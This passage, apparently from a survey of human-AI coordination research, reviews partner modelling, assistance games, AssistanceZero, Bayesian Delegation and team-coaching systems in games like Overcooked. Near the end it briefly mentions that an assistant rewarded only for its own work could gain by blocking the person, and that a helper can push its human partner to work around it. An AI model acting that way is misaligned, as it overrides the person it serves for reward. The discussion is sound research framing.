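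The results by layout suggest that the clone's quality mattered. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the clone imitated people well, and the agent trained with it outscored both rivals and even pairs of human players. It also did so in Asymmetric Advantages when it started on one side of the kitchen, but from the other side it had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, and the agent did less well. Carroll and colleagues offer these explanations as speculation because they didn't vary the clone's quality within a layout.

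The advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, perhaps because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when the human was in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. A clone doesn't learn during a game, so an agent that trains with one can't learn that people adapt.

The clone may also have helped because of its randomness rather than its likeness to people. It behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent that practised with it met a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their group-trained agents should also have met more variety but still did badly. Those agents may not have been very different from each other, though, so the comparison didn't settle the question.

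### Networks that describe the partner

A clone captures how people play on average, but an agent may also need to know how a particular person plays. ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early attempt to learn this kind of model. It predicts what another agent will do next from a record of that agent's past behaviour. According to Ni and colleagues, it learns which patterns of behaviour are plausible and improves its predictions after observing a new agent for a few steps. It can also infer that agents hold false beliefs when they see only part of their surroundings.

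Inverse planning would infer a partner's false belief using a planner and a list of possible beliefs, while a network like ToMnet has to learn the pattern from examples. In the kitchen, it might learn that cooks who were facing away when the pot filled up tend to walk to the onions anyway.

A prediction doesn't by itself tell the AI cook how to respond. Ni and colleagues' own system, TBS, connects the two. Its networks take in the partner's behaviour so far and output a probability for each of 44 named intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. During training, the researchers take the correct labels from the game. They build the rest of the system as follows:

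1. They train pairs of agents, giving each pair some extra rewards at random so that different pairs develop different habits.
2. They swap partners between pairs and group together the pairs that still work well after the swap.
3. For each group, they train a specialist agent that works well with its members.
4. They train one intention network on each group's behaviour and a general one on all the groups together.

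The grouping depends on how much two pairs, A and B, lose when they exchange partners:

similarity(A, B) = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

If both pairs normally score 100 and the mixed pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7. In the guessing game, the two pairs with different codes would have a similarity of zero.

TBS starts with a randomly chosen specialist because it has no data on a new partner. At every step, it then compares the general network's predictions with those of each group's network and adds up the differences. If the partner keeps collecting plates, for example, the general network starts to predict more plate collecting, so its predictions best match those of the network for a group of plate-fetchers. TBS then switches to that group's specialist.

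Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven layouts with ten agents it had not trained with, each trained with different rewards. They compared it with a single agent trained with the whole pool of partners. TBS matched or beat that agent in six layouts when the players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they couldn't. In Counter Circuit, its lead increased as the researchers enlarged the training pool from 5 agents to 75. They argue that an agent trained with the whole pool tends to learn a compromise strategy that works tolerably with most partners, without learning to distinguish between them.

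The named intentions seem to have contributed less than the rest of the design. Average scores stayed similar when Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with 11 broader ones, 6 very broad ones, or the game's six basic actions. Scores were highest with the detailed intentions and lowest with the basic actions, but removing the groups or the method of choosing a specialist caused clearer drops. TBS mainly depends on predictions that differ between types of partner, and "walks left" can distinguish them almost as well as "intends to fetch an onion". Names make the predictions easier for a person to check.

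Other systems use a latent representation, a set of numbers without predefined meanings that the network learns to compute from the partner's recent behaviour. The agent's policy takes these numbers as an extra input. Ni and colleagues describe several variations. PECAN estimates roughly how skilled the partner is. PALM summarises the partner's policy and adjusts the summary while working with that partner. MESH learns a set of strategies from groups of similar human games and blends them according to how well each one explains the partner's latest actions.

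Any learned summary of a partner can leave out something the agent needs. For example, a network that has learned to describe partners by their skill may give the same description to two experts who go around the counter in opposite directions.

### Adapting from the history alone

*CooT* describes a system that uses the full record of up to five previous games with the partner, rather than a summary of them. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes in this record and the current situation, then outputs a probability for each action the agent could take next. The system doesn't explicitly represent what the partner wants or which type of partner it is.

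To create the training data, the researchers gave simulated partners hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes. For each of 36 partners, they also trained a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most with that partner. CooT learned to predict the best response's action, â, in a situation s from a record C of earlier games, by minimising

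loss = −log P(â | s, C)

The researchers sampled the situation separately from the games in the record, so CooT couldn't just continue the latest sequence and had to infer the partner's type from the record.

In the tests, CooT began with an empty record and played 50 games with each unseen partner. The table gives average points per game; each soup earns 20 points. HSP trains one agent with a varied group of partners. HSP-meta adds a latent summary of recent games, and PACE uses a similar summary plus an estimate of which training partner the current one resembles. "Imitation" is a network that copies the best responses without seeing earlier games.

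| Layout | CooT | HSP | HSP-meta | PACE | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 29.8 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 113.2 | 124.1 | 108.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 99.0 |
| All five | 68.8 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 36.0 | 50.8 |

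CooT had its largest lead over all the other methods when there were several recipes and the players could easily pursue different dishes. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each player can do useful work alone, HSP matched CooT without any record of earlier games. Across all the layouts, CooT earned on average only 57% of what the best response to each partner would have earned.

Both systems with latent summaries did worse overall than plain HSP. The researchers suspect that the summaries preserved every detail of the games equally instead of highlighting what matters for coordination, and that they became misleading with unfamiliar partners. The researchers built HSP-meta themselves, so other designs might do better, but it didn't consistently beat HSP even after they searched for better settings.

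CooT needed up to about 15 games to adjust to a new partner. When the researchers suddenly replaced one simulated partner with another, it recovered within one to six games. It performed worse when given more than five games of history, probably because the older games no longer reflected how it and its partner were playing. CooT would have to adapt faster than this to work with a person who changes plans halfway through making a soup.

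The researchers also tested four agents with 36 people in Coordination Ring, with eight rounds per agent. Teams with CooT scored 63.5 points on average, compared with 53.0 for an agent trained with a deliberately varied group, 51.0 for one trained by imitation and 40.5 for HSP. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, though its rating for how well it adapted was only slightly higher than its closest rival's, at 3.1 against 2.9.

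HSP narrowly outscored CooT with simulated partners in the same layout but came last with human partners. Rankings based on simulated partners, including those for TBS, may therefore not hold for people.

### Varied partners and no human data

Strouse and colleagues tested how well an agent could learn to cooperate without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately from different random starting points. Because these agents never train together, they can settle on different conventions. The researchers also save a version of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. The early versions stand in for beginners.

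A new agent then trains with all 96 versions. These versions no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

The agent cooperated better when its training partners included early, less skilled versions as well as experts. With a cloned model of a human as the agent's partner, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game if the agent had trained with the early versions and 4.7 if it hadn't. With a partner that acted at random, the team delivered 8.6 soups with that training and 1.0 without it. An agent trained only with experts apparently doesn't learn what to do when its partner leaves a job undone. Also varying the design of the partners' neural networks didn't improve the results further.

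In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and layouts. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with any other agent, including one that had practised with a human clone. In every layout, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others. Participants preferred this agent to all the others. Some commented that certain partners seemed to know to move around them, while other partners got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

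The Fictitious Co-Play agent also learned to use the pots more as people do, without ever observing a person. In kitchens with two pots, people and this agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need a model built from human data to work well with people in this game. It also supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, because variety alone beat training with a clone. The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the clone, since Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per layout, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. However, they report that their clones were broadly comparable, better in three layouts and worse in two.

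Strouse and colleagues also acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of training partners. Their method assumes that the designer knows what earns points and that the person wants to earn them. If a player cared more about keeping the kitchen tidy than about serving soup, no amount of practice with partners trained to serve soup would prepare the agent to work with that player.

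Designers can also make agents' conventions easier for people to guess. People without a shared language may hold up three fingers to ask for three objects, because the gesture resembles its meaning. Ma, Liu and colleagues found in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (2022) that agents learn such conventions more easily if their neural networks process the features of actions and observations together. Their agents coordinated with people without training on human data.

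### Partner models that nobody designed

The Fictitious Co-Play agent had a memory, so it could in principle learn about its partner during a game. It may have formed a partner model that its designers didn't build in. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for such a model directly.

Their agents used a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next as a memory. The researchers rewarded the agents only for making soup and gave them no component for modelling others. In the main experiment, partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could decide which job its partner worked on, so it benefited from finding out what the partner was good at.

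After training, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to look for information about the partner. A linear probe predicts one fact, here the partner's speed at a job, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Because the probe is so simple, success suggests that the hidden state already contains the information in a fairly direct form. The researchers trained the probes on some games with each partner and tested them on others.

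At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. The agent also acted as though it had this information, because it tended to give partners the job they did faster. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the other job. Its hidden state also shifted towards its usual pattern with partners of the new kind.

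Agents modeled their partners poorly when they couldn't decide what those partners worked on. They met the same variety of partners, but the probes recovered much less from them about the partners' speeds, even less than from an agent trained with only one partner. The agent's own speed also mattered. If it was too fast, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. In both cases, knowing more about the partner would have changed little about what the agent should do.

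Another experiment used "blind" agents, which couldn't see their partner and sensed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held. The partners prepared onions with varying reliability, from near-perfect play to random actions. When paired with partners they hadn't trained with, blind agents that had trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per game. Those that had trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and agents without memory averaged 1.08.

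Memory and varied training clearly helped, presumably because an agent could notice whether the jobs it left to its partner got done. But these figures measure only the blind agents' performance. The probe results come from the agents that could see their partners, so they don't show what the blind agents represented.

The representations were also simple, capturing how fast a partner worked. A cook's false belief about a pot or plan for the next soup is harder to infer and changes more often. All the partners were programs. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information, but not that the agent uses it. The agent probably did use it, since the partners' jobs matched their strengths, but altering that part of the hidden state during a game would test this more directly.

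These findings weaken the claim that a designer must build a partner model into the system, but they don't show that cooperation works without one. In the main experiment, the hidden states of the best-performing agents contained the most information about their partners.

### What structure buys and what it costs

If partner models can form by themselves, the reason to build one deliberately is that it might need less data or might work in more situations. The driving experiment by Swamy and colleagues is relevant to both possibilities. Besides the theory-of-mind model and the direct predictor, which they call a "black-box" model, they tested a model-free learner, which has no model of the driver and adjusts its own driving by trial and error.

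The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data than the other two systems and still scored far lower. The other two also had a model of how cars move and could plan ahead, so part of the gap is unrelated to modeling people.

The black-box model needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind model, and the kind of data mattered too. Collecting more data from the robot's own driving didn't help, because a robot that never merges in front of other drivers gets no examples of them making room for it. The black-box model improved only when the researchers added examples from a robot that already used the best manoeuvre.

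The theory-of-mind model avoided this trap because it includes the assumption that drivers dislike collisions. But Swamy and colleagues concede that it could have fallen into the same trap if they had started it differently and its data had contained no sign of drivers reacting to each other.

They then built eight altered drivers that violated the theory's assumptions. One couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one swerved whenever the robot turned slightly towards its lane, and another stopped in panic when a car came close behind. The theory-of-mind robot initially performed better with all eight. With enough data, the black-box robot performed as well in most cases, but not better.

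That result makes the theory look better than it is, because a mistaken partner model does harm only if it leads the system to choose a worse action. Several of the altered drivers were slower or less forceful than the original, so it was easy to merge in front of them. With the aggressive driver, the theory's mistake happened to make up for the robot's short-sighted planning. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot drove up behind a driver to make them move out of the way, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

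Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program an exact model of its simulated partner, and it performed well. When they instead gave it a clone built from the other half of the human data, the two players got stuck in loops. An agent that had learned by reinforcement to work with a clone coped much better with the same kind of mismatch. A planner follows its model's predictions closely, so even small errors in them can make it keep repeating moves that don't work.

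Structure therefore helps most when data are scarce or the situation is new, but it also introduces bias. A model built on the assumption that people plan far ahead will keep mispredicting those who don't, however many games it is trained on, while a flexible network can eventually learn what they do.

An explicit model can also carry what it learns about a person from one task to another, which is harder for a policy trained on a single task. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The reason matters for the next chore, because the person may prefer that arrangement or may be unable to lift the object.

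One system represents the partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities. After each task, it simulates how the two partners would have done the task under many possible lists, and favours the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It then uses its estimate of the partner's capabilities to plan the next task, even if the goal is different. In simulations, it recovered the hidden capabilities after a few tasks, without practising with a population of partners beforehand.

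The basic version compares the person's behaviour with a single optimal plan, so it can wrongly infer an inability from an odd choice. If a cook walks the long way round the counter, it may infer that the cook can't use the short way. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 *Overcooked* games from 15 people and found that their behaviour often didn't match the single plan. Comparing each game with a range of plausible plans gave substantially better estimates of the players' capabilities. This version still assumes that capabilities limit what people do, but not that people always choose the best plan. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the better estimates would have improved the teamwork.

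## Choosing how to help under uncertainty about the partner

An AI cook that gives "onion" a probability of 0.88 still has to decide whether to go and get a plate or keep watching the human. The better choice depends on how much a wrong guess would set the team back compared with waiting.

### Acting now or watching one more step

In the inverse planning example, the human wants either an onion or a plate, each goal starts with probability 0.5, and β = 1. Suppose fetching the item the human isn't fetching scores 10 points, while duplicating the human's trip scores 2. Watching the human take one more step subtracts 1 point.

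Before the human moves, the expected value of acting is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

If the AI cook watches one step, the posterior for the goal that the step points to rises to 0.881. It then fetches the other item, and after subtracting the cost of watching, it can expect

0.881 × 10 + 0.119 × 2 − 1 ≈ 8.05

So it should watch. Suppose the human steps left. Acting now is worth 0.881 × 10 + 0.119 × 2, or about 9.05. If the AI cook watches again, there is a probability of 0.79 that the human steps left, which raises the posterior for "onion" to 0.982, and a probability of 0.21 that the human steps right, which returns it to 0.5. The value of watching is therefore

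0.79 × (0.982 × 10 + 0.018 × 2) + 0.21 × 6 − 1 ≈ 8.05

Now it should act, because watching another step can't improve its choice. A left step would confirm the trip to the plates, and a right step would only make the two trips equally good. Even certainty about the goal would be worth no more than 10 − 1 = 9.

At the start, watching improves the expected result by 3.05 points before subtracting the penalty for delay, so the AI cook should act at once if the penalty for one step is larger than that. The value of a clarifying question can be worked out the same way, with the human's answer in place of the observed step. Watching is less valuable when the human's steps are less informative. With β = 0.5, one step raises the posterior only to 0.73, and the value of watching at the start falls from 8.05 to 6.85.

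An assistant has more reason to keep watching before it acts when a wrong guess would do more damage. Suppose a wrong guess ruins the soup and loses 20 points instead of earning 2. At a posterior of 0.88, acting is then worth about 6.4 points and watching another step is worth at least 7.6, so the better choice changes from acting to waiting even though the assistant's belief about the human is the same.

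### Assistance games

This calculation uses the human's actions as clues but assumes that the human ignores the AI cook. A human who knows that the AI cook is watching may walk in a way that makes the plan obvious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game that covers the choices of both players. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game, a cooperative game in which the human and the AI share one objective that only the human knows at the start.

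The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the actions change the state. A parameter θ encodes what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. They try to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

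The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the reward is. It doesn't take on the person's desires as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not want coffee itself.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human gains by teaching the robot. In one example, the human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

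A human who acts as though alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human's own work is worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects people to make what they like best would infer that this person is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total is then about 4 points higher.

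Inverse planning normally assumes that people act efficiently for their own purposes, which rules out this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect people to act less efficiently when they know a system is learning from them.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An assistance game has two decision-makers with different information, which usually makes planning extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner acts without seeing part of the situation. Here the planner is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule listing an action for every possible θ. The human then follows the entry for the true θ.

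This reduction implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to store the history that led to that posterior. This gives a formal reason to compute the posterior, at least when the human follows the matching policy.

The coordinator's rules are what make the problem intractable. The number of choices at each step is

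|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

where |Aᴴ| and |Aᴿ| are the numbers of actions available to the human and the robot, and |Θ| is the number of possible goals. With the kitchen game's six actions and two goals, there are 6² × 6 = 216 choices. With ten goals, there are more than 360 million. The time that exact algorithms need also grows exponentially with the number of choices, so they can solve only very small games, according to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

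The theory also assumes that the players could agree on the best pair of policies before the human learned θ. If several pairs are equally good, as when either cook could fetch the plate, the theory doesn't determine which one a human and a robot who have just met will follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### AssistanceZero

The calculation is easier if the designer fixes a model of how the human acts for each goal and looks only for the robot's best response. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AssistanceZero*, using a building game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and place or break blocks. A correct placement or removal earns both of them a point, and an incorrect one loses a point. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible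 houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, and its reward also varied with the human's actions. The researchers believe PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from this one noisy signal.

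AssistanceZero separates these jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. From the history of the game, the network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how many points are still to come. The search then repeats these steps:

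1. It selects an assistant action that has scored well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends.
2. It draws a human action at random from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses, weighted by their predicted probabilities.
4. When it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, it adds the network's estimate of the remaining points and updates the values of the actions that led there.

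In step 3, the network uses the simulated human action when predicting the house. The search can therefore find that waiting is worthwhile because the human's next block will reveal something about the house. This is the same value of watching that appeared in the kitchen example.

The researchers tested the assistants on unfamiliar houses with a simulated human that they had trained by imitation:

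| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the researchers' adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose its actions directly. Its advantage therefore came from what it learned during training, not from extra computation during the game.

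The assistant also needed a realistic model of a human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people. In five minutes, people built 42% of a house on average. One model maximised reward with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. It built 96% and predicted people's individual actions very poorly. The best imitation model predicted actions well but built only 17%, apparently because small errors accumulated. A combination of imitation and search predicted actions almost as well and built 44%. Assistants trained with the purely reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with the other models.

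The researchers then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving an experienced human player 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1, and a network trained to imitate a human assistant 1.7. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Some were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others.

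This is good evidence that an assistant can plan around an uncertain goal even when it can't list all the possible goals. It is weaker evidence that explicitly predicting the goal caused the result, because AssistanceZero also differed from the other methods in how it searched and trained. The sample was small. Participants also had a fixed blueprint to follow, whereas people building their own house might change their minds. The game's definition excludes such changes too, since θ stays the same throughout.

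### Dividing the work without messages

In Overcooked, both cooks know the goal but not who will do which job. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation for this kind of problem. Its agents prepare dishes such as salad, which requires chopping a tomato and a lettuce, putting both on a plate and delivering it. The agents can't send messages and never train together.

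Each agent considers every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations: two in which the agents split the work, and two in which they work on the same sub-task together. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It rules out allocations with sub-tasks that can't start yet, and gives a higher prior to those that the team can finish sooner.
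2. It updates the probability of each allocation from what everyone has done so far.
3. It selects the most probable allocation and plans its own next action for the sub-task it has in that allocation.

For the update, it multiplies the prior by the probability of every agent's action under the allocation:

P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × Π exp(β × Q(action, assigned sub-task))

The product runs over all the agents and all the steps so far, and Q is the value of an action for the agent's assigned sub-task. This is inverse planning, but it infers allocations of sub-tasks instead of goals. The agent includes its own past actions but ignores what it knows about its own intentions, so it reasons as an outside observer would. Agents that see the same actions therefore tend to reach similar conclusions, as in the shared-agency models described earlier.

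If the chosen allocation gives the agents different sub-tasks, each agent predicts how the others will move and plans around them. If agents share a sub-task, each plans as if one planner controlled everyone on that sub-task, then carries out its own part. This lets two agents pass a tomato over a counter, for example, when neither could chop it alone.

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. "Uniform priors" starts with all allocations equally likely, and "fixed beliefs" never updates the initial probabilities. "Divide and conquer" doesn't allow two agents to share a sub-task, and "greedy" does whatever it can finish soonest. A game ended after 100 steps if the dish wasn't ready. A "shuffle" is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping left and then right:

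| Agent | Steps with a copy of itself | Sub-tasks completed with a copy | Shuffles with a copy | Steps with other types of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 48.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 63.4 |

A pair of agents with fixed beliefs needed only about two more steps than a pair using Bayesian Delegation. So on average, sensible initial expectations and the option of sharing a sub-task contributed much more than learning from the partner's behaviour. Learning mattered most when a counter divided the kitchen and the recipe was a salad. Neither agent could make the salad alone, and they could combine the ingredients in three orders, so agents that didn't learn could only settle on the same order by luck. With teams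 of three, the gap between Bayesian Delegation and fixed beliefs grew to about seven steps.

With other types of partner, Bayesian Delegation took only 0.6 fewer steps than uniform priors, which is within the margin of error. But it did improve the results of weaker partners. A greedy agent took 58.9 steps when paired with Bayesian Delegation, compared with 71.1 when paired with another greedy agent.

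Wang and colleagues asked 45 people to watch six scenes and judge which sub-tasks these agents were doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched their judgements more closely than the alternatives' did. This supports its model of how observers interpret cooking, but no people played with the agents, so the study doesn't show that a person would find Bayesian Delegation a good partner.

The agents also can't tell when their own part of a shared sub-task is finished. A cook who has passed the lettuce across a counter for someone else to chop should move on to the next job, but Bayesian Delegation treats the sub-task as unfinished until the chopping is done.

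### When to interrupt a team

Bayesian Delegation assumes that all the agents know the recipe and see each other's actions. In a search-and-rescue team, two people may each think that the other is covering a room. Yuening Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, designed a coordinator called TARS for teams whose members may misunderstand the plan or each other's part in it. TARS maintains probabilities over what each member believes about the plan, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. It intervenes only when the team's risk of failure exceeds a set limit:

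P(team fails | what TARS has observed) > Δ

Suppose the two cooks can talk, and a soup will burn in half the cases where the human wrongly believes that the pot still needs an onion. In the earlier example, the probability of that false belief started at 0.30 and rose to 0.67 after the human took two steps towards the onions. The risk of a burnt soup would rise from 0.15 to about 0.34. With a limit of 0.2 on this risk, the AI cook would stay quiet at first and speak after the second step. With a limit of 0.1, it would speak immediately.

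MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes an AI coordinator that can correct team members' beliefs about each other, tell them what to do or ask questions. It might tell a rescuer that a colleague has already gone to a certain room, or that nobody is searching another area. In one simulation, a robot had to match a container to the drink a human had chosen. When the robot misunderstood the choice, the coordinator told it what the human intended. The coordinator has to start with a list of possible beliefs, so it can miss a misunderstanding that its designers didn't foresee. The researchers also want to reduce the computation it needs.

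Using a risk limit leads to different decisions from weighing average harms and benefits. If the limit is 0.2, TARS stays silent at a risk of 0.15 even when a short message would prevent a serious failure. At a risk of 0.34, it intervenes even if the interruption does more harm than the failure would. The designer has to choose a limit that suits the stakes.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, used the comparison of costs and benefits for an AI coach. Their system learns from recorded games how people with different intentions behave. During a new game, it infers what each teammate intends and estimates the score if they continue. It then finds the combination of intentions with the highest expected score, and interrupts if

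expected score with the best intentions − expected score now > cost of interrupting + safety margin

The researchers tested the coach with 60 people, each paired with a robot teammate. In one task, the pair had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck together. In the other, they had to rescue seven flood victims, sometimes together and sometimes separately. The teammates could see only part of the map and couldn't communicate. When the coach intervened, it paused the task and recommended a plan, which the person could ignore.

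In the box task, coached teams scored 90.8 on average after losing one point per interruption, compared with 78.6 for teams without a coach. In the flood task, coached teams rescued 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3. Both improvements were statistically significant. The coach intervened about four times in the box task and twice in the flood task.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from inferring intentions. The coach saw the whole map, so its advice also gave people information they couldn't get themselves. Comparing this coach with one that reported only the robot's location would help separate these effects. Seo and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated TARS with human team members.

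### Helping too early

In the kitchen example, an AI cook that acts at a posterior of 0.88 will still duplicate the human's trip about one time in eight. That error rate is acceptable when a mistake does little harm. A confident but wrong posterior is a more serious problem. It can arise when the AI cook's hypotheses leave out the possibility that the human is only stepping out of the way. Watching the human for longer then appears to have no value, although this is when it would be most useful.

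Bayesian Delegation protects less against mistakes than the decision rule, because it always acts on the most probable allocation, even if another is almost as likely, and doesn't consider how bad a mistake would be. The agent reconsiders after every step, so it can turn back if it has walked the wrong way, but the method would need another safeguard for actions that are hard to undo.

AssistanceZero does take possible mistakes into account. If a block has a probability p of being correct, placing it has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so placing blocks that are less than 50% likely to be correct loses points on average. The assistant can also start with work that suits most houses, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until the person's plan is clearer. CLIPS, the system that combined words with actions, similarly unlocked a door that would be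 useful for either of two goals. But avoiding mistakes in these ways again depends on accurate probabilities, and every correction takes some of the person's time.

A coach can also interrupt too early, and people may stop listening if its advice is often wrong. Seo and colleagues used simulations to choose the safety margin, setting it at five points in the box task and 0.1 victims in the flood task. But waiting for more evidence can delay advice, and one participant complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

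### Making the person adapt to the helper

A helper can raise the team's score by getting the person to work around it. In the trial by Carroll and colleagues, for example, people learned to keep the self-play agent's preferred route clear. A shared reward doesn't prevent this, because the team earns the same points whoever adapts. Unless the reward includes the person's effort or annoyance, the helper isn't rewarded for reducing them.

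Some adaptation by the human is useful, such as making one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot. But the human must learn how the robot will interpret that choice, which takes effort. Someone who makes one of each for another reason would mislead the robot.

When PPO failed, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself. AssistanceZero avoids that incentive by counting both players' work in the reward.

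Another way to reduce the burden on the person is to model how they differ from an ideal planner. Someone who dislikes risk may take a longer route to avoid a likely collision, but an AI cook that assumes a rational, risk-neutral partner will keep planning for the shorter one. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang designed an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk and adapts to it. In simulations, it coordinated better and fitted its partner's risk preferences more closely than an agent that assumed a rational partner. Smith and Zhang haven't shown that this advantage holds with people, whose attitudes to risk may be less consistent than a simulated partner's.

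The usual measures of success can also hide how much the person adapts. In the Minecraft study, the main measure of effort was how many blocks the person placed or broke. An assistant could lower that number while making the person wait, walk around it or check its work.

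## Language-model agents that reason about their partners

Bayesian Delegation needs a designer to write out the recipe, the sub-tasks and the value of each action in code. A language model can work from a description in ordinary English, and its training has already given it general knowledge about cooking and people. To turn a language model into a partner, designers usually place it in a loop:

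1. A program describes the current state of the game in text, including where both players are, what they hold and what is in the pots.
2. The language model considers what the partner is probably doing and picks a skill, such as "fetch a clean plate", from a list of those currently possible.
3. A conventional program, the controller, carries out the skill step by step.
4. When the skill is finished or has become impossible, the loop starts again.

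This saves the model from replying at every step. But a skill may take 20 steps, and the partner may change plans in the meantime.

ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds, both from 2024, are language-model agents that reason about their partners. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) adapted both to a burrito-making extension of Overcooked-AI in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. Their version of ProAgent prompts the model to infer the partner's intent from the partner's position, held object and nearby equipment, and to avoid duplicating the partner's work. The scene description also includes a guess at that intent, generated by a simple rule. The model then returns one skill.

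Hypothetical Minds keeps a list of written hypotheses about the partner's strategy, such as "this player looks after the plates". Each comes with a prediction of what the partner will do next and a score, v. The language model checks the predictions against the partner's latest actions, and the program updates each score:

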